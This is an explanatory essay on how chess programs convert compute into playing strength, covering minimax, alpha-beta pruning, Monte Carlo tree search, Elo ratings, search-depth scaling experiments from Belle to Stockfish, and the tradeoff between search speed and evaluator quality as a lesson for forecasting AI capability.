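# Search Speed, Evaluation Quality and the Forecasting of AI Capability from Compute

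## How a game program turns computation into playing strength

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often start from compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a system performs. Compute is a convenient starting point because people can count it, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Analysts can project the total forward from chip performance, prices and planned spending. But the projection doesn't show what the future system will be able to do, which is what most readers of a forecast want to know. To predict that, a forecaster needs a conversion rule, such as "ten times the compute brings this much more capability", and some reason to think the rule will hold beyond the data it was based on.

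Game-playing programs are among the oldest places to look for a rule that predicts AI capability from compute, and chess programs have the longest record. The rules of chess have stayed the same for decades, and players are rated numerically from their results against each other. Designers of chess machines had few chances to test them against strong humans, so they had to predict where the machines would land on the human rating scale, as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. A program's strength depends on how many positions it examines and how well it judges each one. Experimenters can vary one while holding the other fixed, which most tests of AI don't allow.

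### From a position to a move

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the basic design of a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any working chess computer existed. The program stores the board as a list of numbers, one per square, and generates every legal move, typically 30 to 35. It makes the first move on its internal board, lists the opponent's replies, makes the first of those, and so on. A move by one player is called a ply, each position examined is a node, and the branching continuations form a tree.

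If the program could follow every branch to checkmate or a draw, it would not need to estimate how good a position is. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 variations from the starting position, and that a machine calculating one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. So the program stops after some number of plies and uses an evaluator to give each position it has reached a numerical score.

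Shannon's example evaluation function counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total. It deducts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. Shannon described the smaller coefficients as rough estimates. Later programmers added many more terms and, as Regan notes, set the weights by massive empirical testing.

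The program then uses minimax to choose a move from the values at the ends of the branches. It assumes that White picks the move with the highest value and Black the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions to evaluate. The lowest values Black can reach after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first. With more plies, the program takes maxima and minima in turn until it gets back to the current position.

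A program can misjudge a position if it stops searching in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is White capturing a queen, the evaluator scores White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted programs to evaluate only quiet positions, and programs since have extended the search along captures and checks until they reach one.

Search can make up for a weak evaluator, up to a point. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, gives the example of a classic attacking position with equal material in which an evaluator alone would give White a small edge. Searching a few plies ahead finds a bishop sacrifice next to the black king that leads to checkmate or a gain of material, and even a crude piece count can score the resulting positions correctly. His counterexample is a 2008 game between the program Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The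 pawns had locked the board, and Rybka, ahead on material, avoided a draw by repetition and eventually made a losing move. Its evaluator misjudged the pawn structure, and its search did not reach far enough to expose the mistake.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The search tree grows exponentially with depth. If every position has w legal moves, a search of d plies reaches w^d final positions. With 35 moves and six plies, that is 35^6, or about 1.8 billion. Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, applied this to a machine that evaluated a million positions a second, which was fast at the time. The standard tournament rate of 40 moves in two hours allows 180 seconds a move, so the machine could evaluate 180 million positions per move. That is enough for five plies (about 53 million) but far too few for six.

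Programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. Shannon's nine positions show how. Suppose the program has finished with White's first move and found that it guarantees +1. The first black reply it examines to the second move evaluates to −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less, whatever the two remaining replies are worth. Since White can already get +1, the program drops the second move without evaluating those replies. If it also happens to try Black's best reply to the third move first, it drops that move after one evaluation too. It has then evaluated five of the nine positions and found the same move and value as full minimax.

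In a deeper tree, the program carries two numbers down each branch. Alpha is the minimum value White is already guaranteed elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the maximum value Black already has a way to limit White to. The program abandons a branch once it can no longer produce a value between the two.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Had the −7 reply come last, the program would have examined all three replies to White's second move. In the best case, with the strongest move first everywhere, the number of final positions is

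w^⌊d/2⌋ + w^⌈d/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 down and up. The formula has a fairly simple explanation. To prove that White can get at least a certain value, the program needs one good white move at each white turn, but it must check every black reply. The branching therefore happens at only half of the levels. Proving that White can get no more takes a second tree of the same kind with the roles reversed, and the two trees share one final position. For Shannon's example the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For 35 moves and six plies it gives 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749, a reduction by a factor of about 21,000. Plaat's budget of 180 million positions would stretch to ten plies, since a perfectly ordered ten-ply search needs about 105 million.

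Real programs do not know the best move in advance, but they can guess well by searching to a shallow depth first and using the result to order moves for the next, deeper pass. They also store positions they have examined, in case another sequence of moves leads to them. Regan summarises the effect with the effective branching factor, the factor by which the work grows with each extra ply. Cutoffs alone reduce it from above 30 to about 6. Programs get it below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, but the result may then differ from full minimax at the stated depth.

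A forecaster can use the effective branching factor to convert compute into search depth. If each ply multiplies the work by b, then searching N nodes reaches a depth of roughly log N / log b plies. Doubling the nodes adds about a fifth of a ply when b is 35, two fifths when b is 6, and a whole ply when b is 2. A programmer who lowers b therefore gains more depth from each doubling of compute, even with the same chips and evaluator.

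Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly, one path at a time. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the moves with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. Q is the average value of the positions reached through a move so far. U, in the form that *Chess AI* (2021) gives, is C × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move), where P is the network's probability for the move and C controls how widely the program explores. A move with a high P and few visits therefore gets a bonus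 that shrinks as its visits increase. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. After many simulations, it plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest ones up to the root. This explanation must be incomplete, since by 2022, according to Klein, the strongest chess programs combined alpha-beta search with simpler neural networks.

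### The compute budget

Whatever the search method, one piece of accounting applies to every move:

compute per move = nodes × cost per node.

Shannon calculated in 1950 that three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. At a microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, a machine would take more than 16 minutes to choose each move.

For each node, the program spends time generating moves, updating the board and running the evaluator. A slower evaluator therefore means fewer nodes in a fixed amount of computing time. If each node takes ten times as long, the program examines a tenth as many, which reduces its search depth by about 1.3 plies at an effective branching factor of 6. Designers faced this tradeoff whenever they considered adding a feature to an evaluator. To search more positions per second, the leading machines of the 1980s and 1990s, up to IBM's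 Deep Blue, also ran board operations in special-purpose hardware.

AlphaZero is an extreme case of trading search speed for evaluation quality. It searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, searched 70 million. AlphaZero still did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish at a minute per move. However, the match did not compare the programs at equal compute. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, so some of the extra computation AlphaZero used per position came from different hardware that may have provided more compute in total.

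The work per node also varies. Plaat points out that a program spends different amounts of time on final positions, which it evaluates, and interior positions, where it generates moves. Evaluation is slower in many programs, and move generation is slower in some. A node in one program may take much more work than a node in another, so the identity holds for the average work per node of a particular program on particular hardware. It does not determine how strongly that program will play.

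### Measuring strength

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which chess federations adopted for human players and which now serves for programs as well. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If one player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to just under 76%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten.

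One can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a rating difference from a match score. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish, scoring 64 points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. If the games are treated as independent, the statistical margin is about 35 Elo either way. Because a score cannot exceed 100%, a very one-sided match gives little information about the size of the rating difference, and testers learn more from opponents of similar strength.

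The formula uses only rating differences, so the absolute numbers depend on the pool of players. On the international human scale, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master, 2500 is required for a grandmaster, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. Programs have since gone well past 3000, but they mostly play each other, so their ratings are only loosely comparable to human ones. Draws become more common as chess players get stronger, and, as Silver and colleagues note, they compress the scale at the top. The same improvement in play may then earn fewer points there than lower down.

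### What a forecaster is counting

"Compute" can mean training compute or inference compute. Developers use training compute once, to prepare the program for play. AlphaZero's chess version trained for nine hours, using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate 44 million games against itself and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network to fit the results. The finished program uses inference compute each time it chooses a move, and AlphaZero ran on four TPUs for up to a minute per move. The budget identity above covers only inference compute. A trained evaluator also requires training compute, so a forecaster who counts only one of the two will underestimate the compute behind the program's strength.

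The distinction between training compute and search compute is blurry in practice. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games, so much of its training compute went on search. Conventional programs also used training compute, in the test games played to develop their hand-designed evaluators.

Search speed, measured in nodes per second, depends on the hardware and on how much computation each node requires. It can rise with no change in compute when a programmer finds a more efficient way to generate moves, and it can fall on faster hardware if the evaluator requires more computation. A chart of nodes per second over the years therefore reflects progress in both chips and programming, and can mislead if read as a chart of compute.

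Forecasters who want to convert compute into capability for modern AI usually use a scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to measurements of many systems to relate performance to model size, the amount of training data or compute. They use the curve to predict how well a larger system should perform. The curve is fitted to systems built with the methods of their time, so extending it assumes that the same relation will continue to hold. To measure the simplest version for a chess program, researchers keep the evaluator fixed, increase the number of positions the program examines, and record how many Elo points each doubling adds.

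## What faster search adds

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, pioneered this experiment in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He had Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply less. Both copies used the same evaluator, so any difference in their results had to come from search depth or luck.

In Ken Thompson's first experiment with the chess machine Belle, the copy searching five plies scored 14.5 points out of 20 against the copy searching four, a difference of about 170 Elo. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 Elo per ply for depths of three to eight plies. In 1983 Thompson and Joe Condon, who had developed Belle's special-purpose circuitry with him, published a larger experiment in which six versions of Belle, searching four to nine plies, all played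 each other. The average gain was 217 Elo per ply.

Converting this into a rule about compute requires the effective branching factor, which Condon and Thompson assumed was 5.5. One more ply therefore takes 5.5 times as many nodes, or about two and a half doublings. At 246 Elo per ply, each doubling of search speed adds about 100 Elo and each tenfold increase adds about 330. The Deep Blue team later used a lower figure of 200 Elo per tenfold increase. Monty Newborn had already suggested 100 points per doubling after comparing different programs' node counts with their tournament results.

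Thompson described the curve of rating against search depth as asymptotic, but said that his experiments covered the steep part and could not show where it flattened. In a 2005 oral history interview, he put Belle at about 2300 when it searched eight plies, and recalled a rough calculation that a program would be world class at 12 or 13. At 246 Elo per ply, twelve plies would have brought Belle to almost 3300, far above any human player, so he must have assumed a much smaller gain per ply.

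### How far to trust self-play

Twenty games are too few to measure this kind of gain. Heinz uses the standard error of a match score w over n games, √(w(1 − w)/n). For 14.5 points out of 20, that is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% range for the true score runs from 53% to 92%. The fifth ply could therefore have been worth anywhere from 20 to 430 Elo.

Other programmers repeated Thompson's experiment. Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk gained about 195 to 230 Elo per ply, in matches of 16 to 80 games. Zugzwang, a parallel program, gained 109 Elo per doubling of search speed through nine doublings, with no sign of slowing. Heinz re-analysed all of these experiments and concluded that none included enough games to measure the differences reliably. He thought detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match. The agreement between the programs is still decent evidence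 that an extra ply was worth about 200 Elo in self-play, but it is little help in judging whether the ninth ply was worth less than the fifth.

In 1990, Hans Berliner and his colleagues on the Hitech team raised a different objection, arguing that projections from programs playing shallower copies of themselves overestimate the gain against other opponents. A plausible reason is that two copies with the same evaluator misjudge the same kinds of position, so the deeper copy's analysis is roughly its opponent's plus one ply. An opponent with a different evaluator can steer the game into positions that both copies misjudge, where the extra ply may not help. Heinz thought self-play was the best method available, but still considered the size of self-play rating differences an unresolved question.

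A fairer test would use outside opponents, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) includes a small one. It rates three saved versions of a neural-network program, each at 64 and at 400 searches per move, from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13. The larger budget added between 311 and 379 Elo, or about 120 to 140 per doubling, which is no smaller than the old self-play figures. However, the 64-search versions played a Stockfish limited to 10,000 nodes per move, rated 2,470, while the 400-search versions played one limited to 20,000 nodes, rated 2,700. Most of the measured gain is therefore the 230-point gap between the two opponents. The gain can be no more accurate than their ratings, so this test does not settle Berliner's objection.

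### Chess, Othello and checkers

In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to explain why chess didn't seem to show the diminishing returns found in Othello and checkers, where each additional ply helped less than the one before. In chess, a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80% of the points, apparently at any depth. The researchers argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that match results hide the effect. They also blamed the unusual length of self-play games, which gives the deeper program more chances to profit from a mistake.

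A toy calculation shows how a high error rate could have this effect. Suppose that the shallower program makes ten serious errors in an average game and the deeper one seven, that the errors occur at random, and that whichever program makes fewer wins. The deeper program then scores about 76%. Now suppose that both programs search much deeper and make a tenth as many errors, 1 and 0.7 per game. The deeper program still makes 30% fewer errors, but in a third of the games both make the same number and draw. Its score falls to about 58%, and its lead falls from around 200 Elo to under 60. As long as the error counts are high, the match score can stay near 80% even though each extra ply removes fewer errors than the last.

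In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) called the apparently linear gains in chess misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs. But they based their case on measures other than match results, such as how often the chess programs Phoenix and The Turk changed their preferred move when they searched deeper in about 1,000 positions. Heinz did not think their case would survive rigorous statistical testing.

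Fierz (2003), in a forum post titled *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, points out that the team behind the checkers program Chinook played matches of only 40 games, too few for a significant result. Fierz repeated the experiment with his own checkers program in much longer matches and found the same decline, this time statistically significant. But he suspected that the cause was peculiar to checkers. Captures are compulsory, so the board empties quickly and the search soon reaches positions that the program can look up in a database of solved endgames. That leaves perhaps 10 to 20 moves in which a program can go wrong, and deeper search reduces that number further. A chess program has around 100 such moves. If his explanation is right, chess should not show the same decline.

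Heinz had already found the decline in chess by then. He used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, with its endgame databases switched off, and played 14,650 games between versions whose search depth differed by one ply. The sixth ply added 159 Elo and the seventh 169. The gain then fell with each ply, to 137, 118, 112, 101 and 84 Elo for the twelfth. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the later plies added less than the earlier ones, but he could not quantify the decline precisely.

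Marsland and Björnsson had worked with Junghanns on the 1997 chess study. In *From Minimax to Manhattan*, they expected diminishing returns to lead designers to put less effort into search algorithms and more into chess knowledge. They thought extra computing speed might help more if a program used it to evaluate positions better.

### The Stockfish 8 table

The experiments so far each covered only a few plies. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) followed one program over a 4,000-fold range of compute. Hippke wanted to know how strong a modern program would have been on old computers, but his table also shows directly how much strength extra nodes add when the evaluator is fixed.

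Hippke tested Stockfish 8, released in 2016, which still used a hand-written evaluator. A public rating list gave it 3302 Elo on an older processor, playing 40 moves in 15 minutes. Hippke calculated that these conditions allowed about 17.5 million nodes per move. His own machine was roughly ten times as fast, so he could match that node count with 90 seconds for 40 moves. He then had Stockfish play against itself with half that time, recorded the rating loss, and repeated the halving until it searched about 4,300 nodes per move.

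In the discussion under the post, he added figures from a similar experiment with Houdini 3, another strong program of the 2010s. The table below compares the two. Houdini's node counts were about 6% lower in each row.

| Halving from (thousand nodes per move) | Stockfish 8 rating before halving | Elo lost, Stockfish 8 | Elo lost, Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | 14 | – |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 20 | – |
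| 4,369 | 3268 | 28 | 79 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 35 | 93 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 108 | 115 |
| 546 | 3097 | 67 | 134 |
| 273 | 3030 | 53 | 136 |
| 137 | 2977 | 175 | 156 |
| 68 | 2802 | 86 | 179 |
| 34 | 2716 | 277 | 208 |
| 17 | 2439 | 201 | 237 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 335 | 280 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | – | 303 |

Halving Stockfish's nodes per move four times, a 16-fold cut, lowers its rating by 97 Elo when it starts from 17.476 million nodes and by 381 Elo when it starts from 546,000. Since 16 is about 10^1.2, dividing these losses by 1.2 gives the loss per tenfold cut, which is about 80 Elo at the top of the table and about 315 in the middle.

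A forecaster with only the measurements from 34 to 546 thousand nodes could extend their slope to 17,476 thousand nodes, a 32-fold increase. This would add 476 Elo and predict a rating of about 3570, but the rating in the table is 3302. The predicted gain is more than twice the actual gain, even though the program, the game and the definition of compute did not change.

The error is larger when estimating how much compute a given improvement needs. On the steeper slope, a gain of 381 Elo takes 16 times as many nodes. At 80 Elo per tenfold increase in nodes, it takes more than 50,000 times as many, assuming the curve does not flatten further. A forecaster trying to predict when an improvement will arrive would therefore be off by many years of hardware progress.

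The exact slopes are less reliable than the overall shape. Hippke played 100 games per step at the top of the table and 1,000 in the lower half, and he acknowledged some "jitter". The losses jump from 35 to 108, fall to 53 and then rise to 175, which is hard to explain except as noise. If half of the games at the top were draws, the margin of error on the 97-Elo total is close to 100 Elo either way. The slope there could be anywhere from near zero to 160 Elo per tenfold increase, which is at most half of the slope in the middle. The losses also come from self-play, so if Berliner was right, they overstate how much the extra nodes would help against other programs.

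Houdini's curve is smoother and shows the same general decline. Over the eight halvings from roughly a million nodes to four thousand, the two programs lose similar amounts, 1,302 Elo for Stockfish and 1,445 for Houdini. Their slopes diverge above a million nodes, where halving twice from about four million lowers Stockfish's rating by 63 Elo and Houdini's by 172. A slope measured on one program may therefore be wrong for another, even at the same number of nodes.

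### Why the gain falls

The growth of the search tree explains only part of the pattern. Because the tree grows exponentially, a fixed Elo gain requires multiplying compute. But if each extra ply multiplied the nodes by the same factor and added the same number of Elo points, every doubling of nodes would add a constant amount, and the table would show equal losses in every row. For the gain per doubling to fall, either later plies must add fewer points or the branching factor must rise with depth.

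In Heinz's matches, draws account for much of the fall in the value of an extra ply, but the deeper version of Fritz also became less dominant in the games that had a winner. Between the match of six plies against five and that of twelve against eleven, the share of draws rose from 30.5% to 52.4%. The deeper version's wins fell from 56.2% to 35.7%, while its losses fell only from 13.3% to 11.9%. Of the games that had a winner, it won 81% in the first match and 75% in the last. As match scores, those shares would mean leads of about 250 and 190 Elo, a fall of roughly a quarter. The actual Elo gain fell by almost half, from 159 to 84.

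Whether this makes the decline an artefact depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A program may keep finding better moves that no longer change the result because its opponent can still hold the draw. That is a real limit for a forecaster predicting match results, but one using Elo as a stand-in for move quality would underestimate the improvement.

Deeper search can also matter less because it changes the chosen move less often. The programmer Ed Schröder logged how often each new iteration led his program Rebel to a different best move, and *The law of diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2002) gives the share as below 2% from 16 plies on. Controlled tests found much higher rates. When Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 test positions, the rate of new best moves stayed around 15% to 17% between 9 and 14 plies. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% for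 his own program, DarkThought, down to 16 plies.

The choice of positions may explain the conflict. A program that plays under a clock reaches 16 plies mostly in simple positions, where the best move is often obvious early, whereas Crafty and DarkThought searched every test position to full depth. Guid and Bratko used three programs to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the rate of decline depends on how favourable the position is and how good the program's evaluator is. Returns can diminish even if the rate of move changes stays steady, since a new move may be only slightly better than the one it replaces.

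The shape of the Stockfish curve may reflect how the program was tuned. Developers test changes to a program in thousands of very fast games, because long games take too much time. Hippke estimated that Stockfish's test games ran at a few million nodes per move and suspected that nobody tuned the program for much smaller budgets. Part of the steep drop at the bottom of the table could come from running Stockfish outside the range it was tuned for. Tuning could also explain the difference between Stockfish and Houdini, though nobody in the discussion had evidence on this.

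### A ceiling or a slow climb

One commenter on Hippke's post doubted that flattening meant much. Thompson had limited computing time and stopped at nine plies, and the commenter suspected that he, like other practitioners, had mistaken a logarithmic curve or a power law for a plateau. This is an easy mistake because, under a logarithmic law, every doubling of compute adds the same amount, but the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much additional compute as the first. The curve therefore looks almost flat on a linear compute axis even while the gains continue.

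If playing strength grew logarithmically with search speed, each doubling of speed would add the same gain. Belle's matches were too short to test this. In the Stockfish and Houdini figures, the gain per doubling clearly falls, so a simple logarithmic law does not fit either program over the whole range. The decline does not show that there is a ceiling, or how close it might be.

Houdini's last measured doubling, from two to four million nodes per move, added 79 Elo. If every later doubling also adds 79, a further thousandfold increase in nodes would add about 790 Elo. But across the table, each doubling adds on average about 87% as much as the one before. If that pattern continues, the same thousandfold increase would add about 400 Elo, and no amount of further search would add more than about 550. The measured points fit the declining pattern better, but they end at four million nodes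 per move, where the two projections still differ little.

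## What a better evaluator is worth in search speed

When more search adds little, a programmer can use the same computation to judge each position more accurately. Nodes are a convenient unit for comparing the two options. A new evaluator's exchange rate is how many times as many nodes a program with the old evaluator needs to play equally well. If the new version searches 100,000 nodes per move and the old version needs 300,000 to score 50% against it, the exchange rate is 3.

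In symbols, let R_old(N) and R_new(N) be the program's ratings with each evaluator when it searches N nodes per move. The exchange rate k is the number for which

R_old(k × N) = R_new(N).

### The break-even rule

Suppose a better evaluator multiplies the total work per node by c. The program can then search only N/c nodes in the time it took to search N, so the change helps only if the exchange rate at N/c nodes exceeds c. Because c covers all the work on a node, including move generation, it can be much smaller than the slowdown of the evaluator itself. If evaluation took a third of the time per node and now takes four times as long, c is 2.

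The same rule in Elo points follows from adding and subtracting R_old(N/c):

R_new(N/c) − R_old(N) = [R_new(N/c) − R_old(N/c)] − [R_old(N) − R_old(N/c)].

The first bracket is the Elo the new evaluator adds when both versions search the same number of nodes. The second is the Elo the old version loses when its nodes are divided by c. The new evaluator makes the engine stronger overall if the first is larger than the second. If each doubling of nodes adds s points, the new evaluator must add more than s × log₂ c points at equal nodes, and a gain of G points gives an exchange rate of 2^(G/s).

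In the Stockfish 8 measurements, halving the nodes per move lowers the rating by 14 Elo when starting from 17.5 million nodes and by 335 when starting from 8,500. An evaluator that doubles the work per node must add more than that to make the engine stronger. If it adds 100 Elo at equal nodes, it will clearly strengthen the engine on a fast machine but badly weaken it on a very slow one. At the top of the table, where a tenfold increase in nodes adds about 80 Elo, a 100-point gain is equivalent to searching about 18 times as many nodes. In the middle, where a tenfold increase adds 315 Elo, it is equivalent to searching about twice as many.

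This suggests that slower but better evaluators become worthwhile on fast hardware first, but the argument assumes that the evaluator's gain stays at 100 points. That gain may shrink, because a deeper search finds some of what a better evaluator would detect, and more frequent draws reduce every rating difference. Draws are the lesser problem, because they reduce the gains from both search and evaluation, and the exchange rate compares node counts at equal strength. But if deeper search reduces the evaluator's gain as fast as it reduces the gain from further search, the exchange rate stays flat and faster hardware does not favour the slower evaluator. Only matches at several time limits can show which of these happens.

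### Search-knowledge curves and the noisy oracle

Game programmers have long drawn this tradeoff as a graph, with the amount of search on one axis and the evaluator's knowledge on the other. Each curve joins combinations that play equally well. Junghanns and Schaeffer observe that either perfect knowledge or exhaustive search would be enough on its own, but neither is feasible in an interesting game, so practical programs use some of both. Moving along a curve towards more knowledge gives the exchange rate, which is how much search the program can give up without getting weaker.

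Drawing such a graph from data requires a measure of knowledge, which has no natural unit comparable to a node. Junghanns and Schaeffer introduced a metric called the "noisy oracle" and used it in chess, Othello and checkers to support a revised version of the graph. In computer science, an oracle is an imagined source of correct answers. A noisy oracle is sometimes wrong, and its error rate can serve as a scale for knowledge. A program with an error-free oracle needs no search, and as errors become more frequent, it needs more search to play equally well.

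But how well search corrects errors depends on how the errors are distributed. In 1980 the researcher Don Beal analysed a simple mathematical model of minimax and was surprised to find that minimax did not make a noisy evaluator's values more reliable. One difficulty is that a program which repeatedly picks the largest of several noisy values tends to pick overestimates. Researchers who later studied the endgame of king and rook against king argued that this bias had hidden the real benefit of searching in the earlier studies. Real evaluators also systematically misjudge whole families of similar positions, which an error rate alone does not capture.

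### Slower simulations in Lines of Action

Some programs, such as Fruit, a chess program of the mid-2000s, have competed at a high level with simple, fast evaluators. Fruit's success fits the break-even rule if the terms its evaluator left out would have weakened its play more by slowing the search than they strengthened it by improving judgement. But Fruit differed from its rivals in other ways, so its results do not show how much the evaluator contributed.

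A cleaner test comes from Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all of their pieces into one group. In *αβ-based Play-outs in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Winands and Björnsson compared two versions of MC-LOA, a program that judges a position by averaging the results of many simulated games played from it, usually to the end. The existing version chose most moves in these games by looking one ply ahead with a sophisticated evaluation function. The new version instead ran a two-ply alpha-beta search, fully evaluating only seven moves at the first ply and five at the second. This cut simulations from 5,100 to 2,200 per second, a factor of 2.3.

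The researchers then played 1,000-game matches between the two versions with equal time per move. With one second, the slower version scored 43.4%, a deficit of about 46 Elo. With five seconds it scored 52.7%, within the margin of error of an even result. With 30 seconds it scored 59.5%, a lead of about 66 Elo. The more careful simulations were therefore worth less than a 2.3-fold increase in search speed at one second and more than that at 30, as one would expect if slower evaluation becomes worthwhile first on fast hardware. Against MIA, the strongest alpha-beta program for the game, the slower version's score rose from 44.8% at one second to 59.9% at 30. The faster version stayed near 50% against MIA at both five and 30 seconds.

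The new version solved 391 of 488 endgame positions with a forced win, and the old one solved 388. The new version took almost 20% more processor time on the 373 positions that both solved. Winands and Björnsson concluded that the new version was stronger because of its better positional play in the opening and middle game, where a program can't calculate to the end.

They also found a limit to this exchange. A third ply in the simulations made the program drastically weaker, and so did considering too many moves at each ply. They expected faster hardware to move this limit.

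### Stockfish's neural evaluator

The largest body of test games on this question comes from Stockfish's switch to a neural network in August 2020. The network, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, each obtained by a moderate-depth search, so it learned to approximate in one step what the old evaluator needed a search to find. A typical chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program saves computation by updating only the affected parts of the network.

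Even so, the network was slower than the hand-written evaluator. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new program searched more than 50 million positions per second, half the speed of traditional Stockfish. Lichess, a chess website that runs Stockfish on volunteers' computers, found a somewhat smaller slowdown when it calibrated its analysis on older processors. Searching 2.25 million nodes with the network took about as long as searching 4 million without it, which makes c about 1.8.

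Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the network and the old evaluator. In 60,000 games on one processor thread, with 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, the network gained 93 Elo. In 40,000 games on eight threads with twice the time, it gained 89. Both margins of error are about 2 points. Both sides had equal time, so these gains already account for the network's slower search.

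The earlier node measurements give a rough estimate of the exchange rate. In the one-thread games, each side had about a quarter of a second per move, enough for perhaps 300,000 nodes with the old evaluator. On the Stockfish 8 curve, gaining 93 Elo from there takes about 2.3 times as many nodes. Multiplying this by the new evaluator's slowdown of 1.8 to 2 gives an exchange rate between 4 and 5. On the curve for Houdini 3, the other program in the table, the exchange rate is about 3.

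The eight-thread games had about 16 times the compute. At that level, quadrupling Stockfish 8's nodes adds only 34 Elo, so a gain of 89 would require more than four times as many nodes, and the exchange rate would be above 7. On Houdini's curve, it would be about 4. These estimates are imprecise because they use curves from older programs and don't account for the work that parallel threads duplicate. But the exchange rate rises with compute on both curves, even though the Elo gain was almost the same in the two matches.

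The number of draws also explains why the Elo gain did not grow. Draws rose from 45% of the games in the one-thread match to 61% in the eight-thread match. The network's share of wins in the other games rose from 74% to 83%, but the extra draws cancelled the effect on the score.

Copeland describes a smaller test, a 600-game tournament on Chess.com's hardware, in which Stockfish with the network finished almost level with Stockfish 11, which lacked it, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, since a lead of 90 Elo should win a 200-game match by about 125 points to 75. The tournament used an earlier network and different conditions, and either could have affected the result. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that by the official release that September, tests in the same Chess.com environment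 had confirmed a lead of about 130 Elo over Stockfish 11.

Programmers soon applied the break-even rule to individual positions. A forum post, *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)*, quotes a patch from 6 August 2020 that used the network only when material was fairly balanced. When one side was far ahead, the old evaluator could quickly return a rough score, which made the network especially slow by comparison. The patch gained about 18 Elo in a test of 3,168 games. That is probably an overestimate, because such tests stop once the evidence is strong enough, which tends to happen during a lucky run.

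Stockfish kept this hybrid for three years, then removed the hand-written evaluator in July 2023. Version 19, released in September 2026, evaluates positions only with neural networks. It has a rating of about 3650 on a public list with 15 minutes for 40 moves, compared with 3302 for Stockfish 8 at the same time control. Improvements in search account for part of that difference, and the ratings depend on which programs are in the pool.

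Some of the later evaluator gains did not require more work per node. The Stockfish project credits version 14's gains to both a new network architecture and better training data, including billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. When better data improves a network of the same size, c stays at 1, so any gain in strength comes without slowing the search. The extra work happens during training.

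### Positions per second and operations per position

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching 1/875 as many positions per second. This ratio counts positions rather than compute, so it doesn't measure how much more efficient AlphaZero was. It is closer to a lower bound on the exchange rate of AlphaZero's evaluator, but AlphaZero also used a different search method, and the match can't separate the two contributions.

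Counting operations instead of positions gives a different comparison. A network of AlphaZero's type has about 40 layers. For each square, a layer combines 256 numbers from every square in the surrounding 3 × 3 block to produce 256 new ones. This takes 9 × 256 × 256 multiplications per square, or about 38 million for all 64 squares, and as many additions. The 40 layers together need roughly 3 billion operations per position. At 80,000 positions per second, AlphaZero would perform about 240 trillion operations per second.

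Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. If each thread executes 3 billion instructions per second, Stockfish executes about 2,700 instructions for each of the 70 million positions it searches per second. AlphaZero would then do about a million times as much work per position, and more than a thousand times as much in total. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because one instruction can perform several network operations, but they are enough to show that AlphaZero did not win by using less computation.

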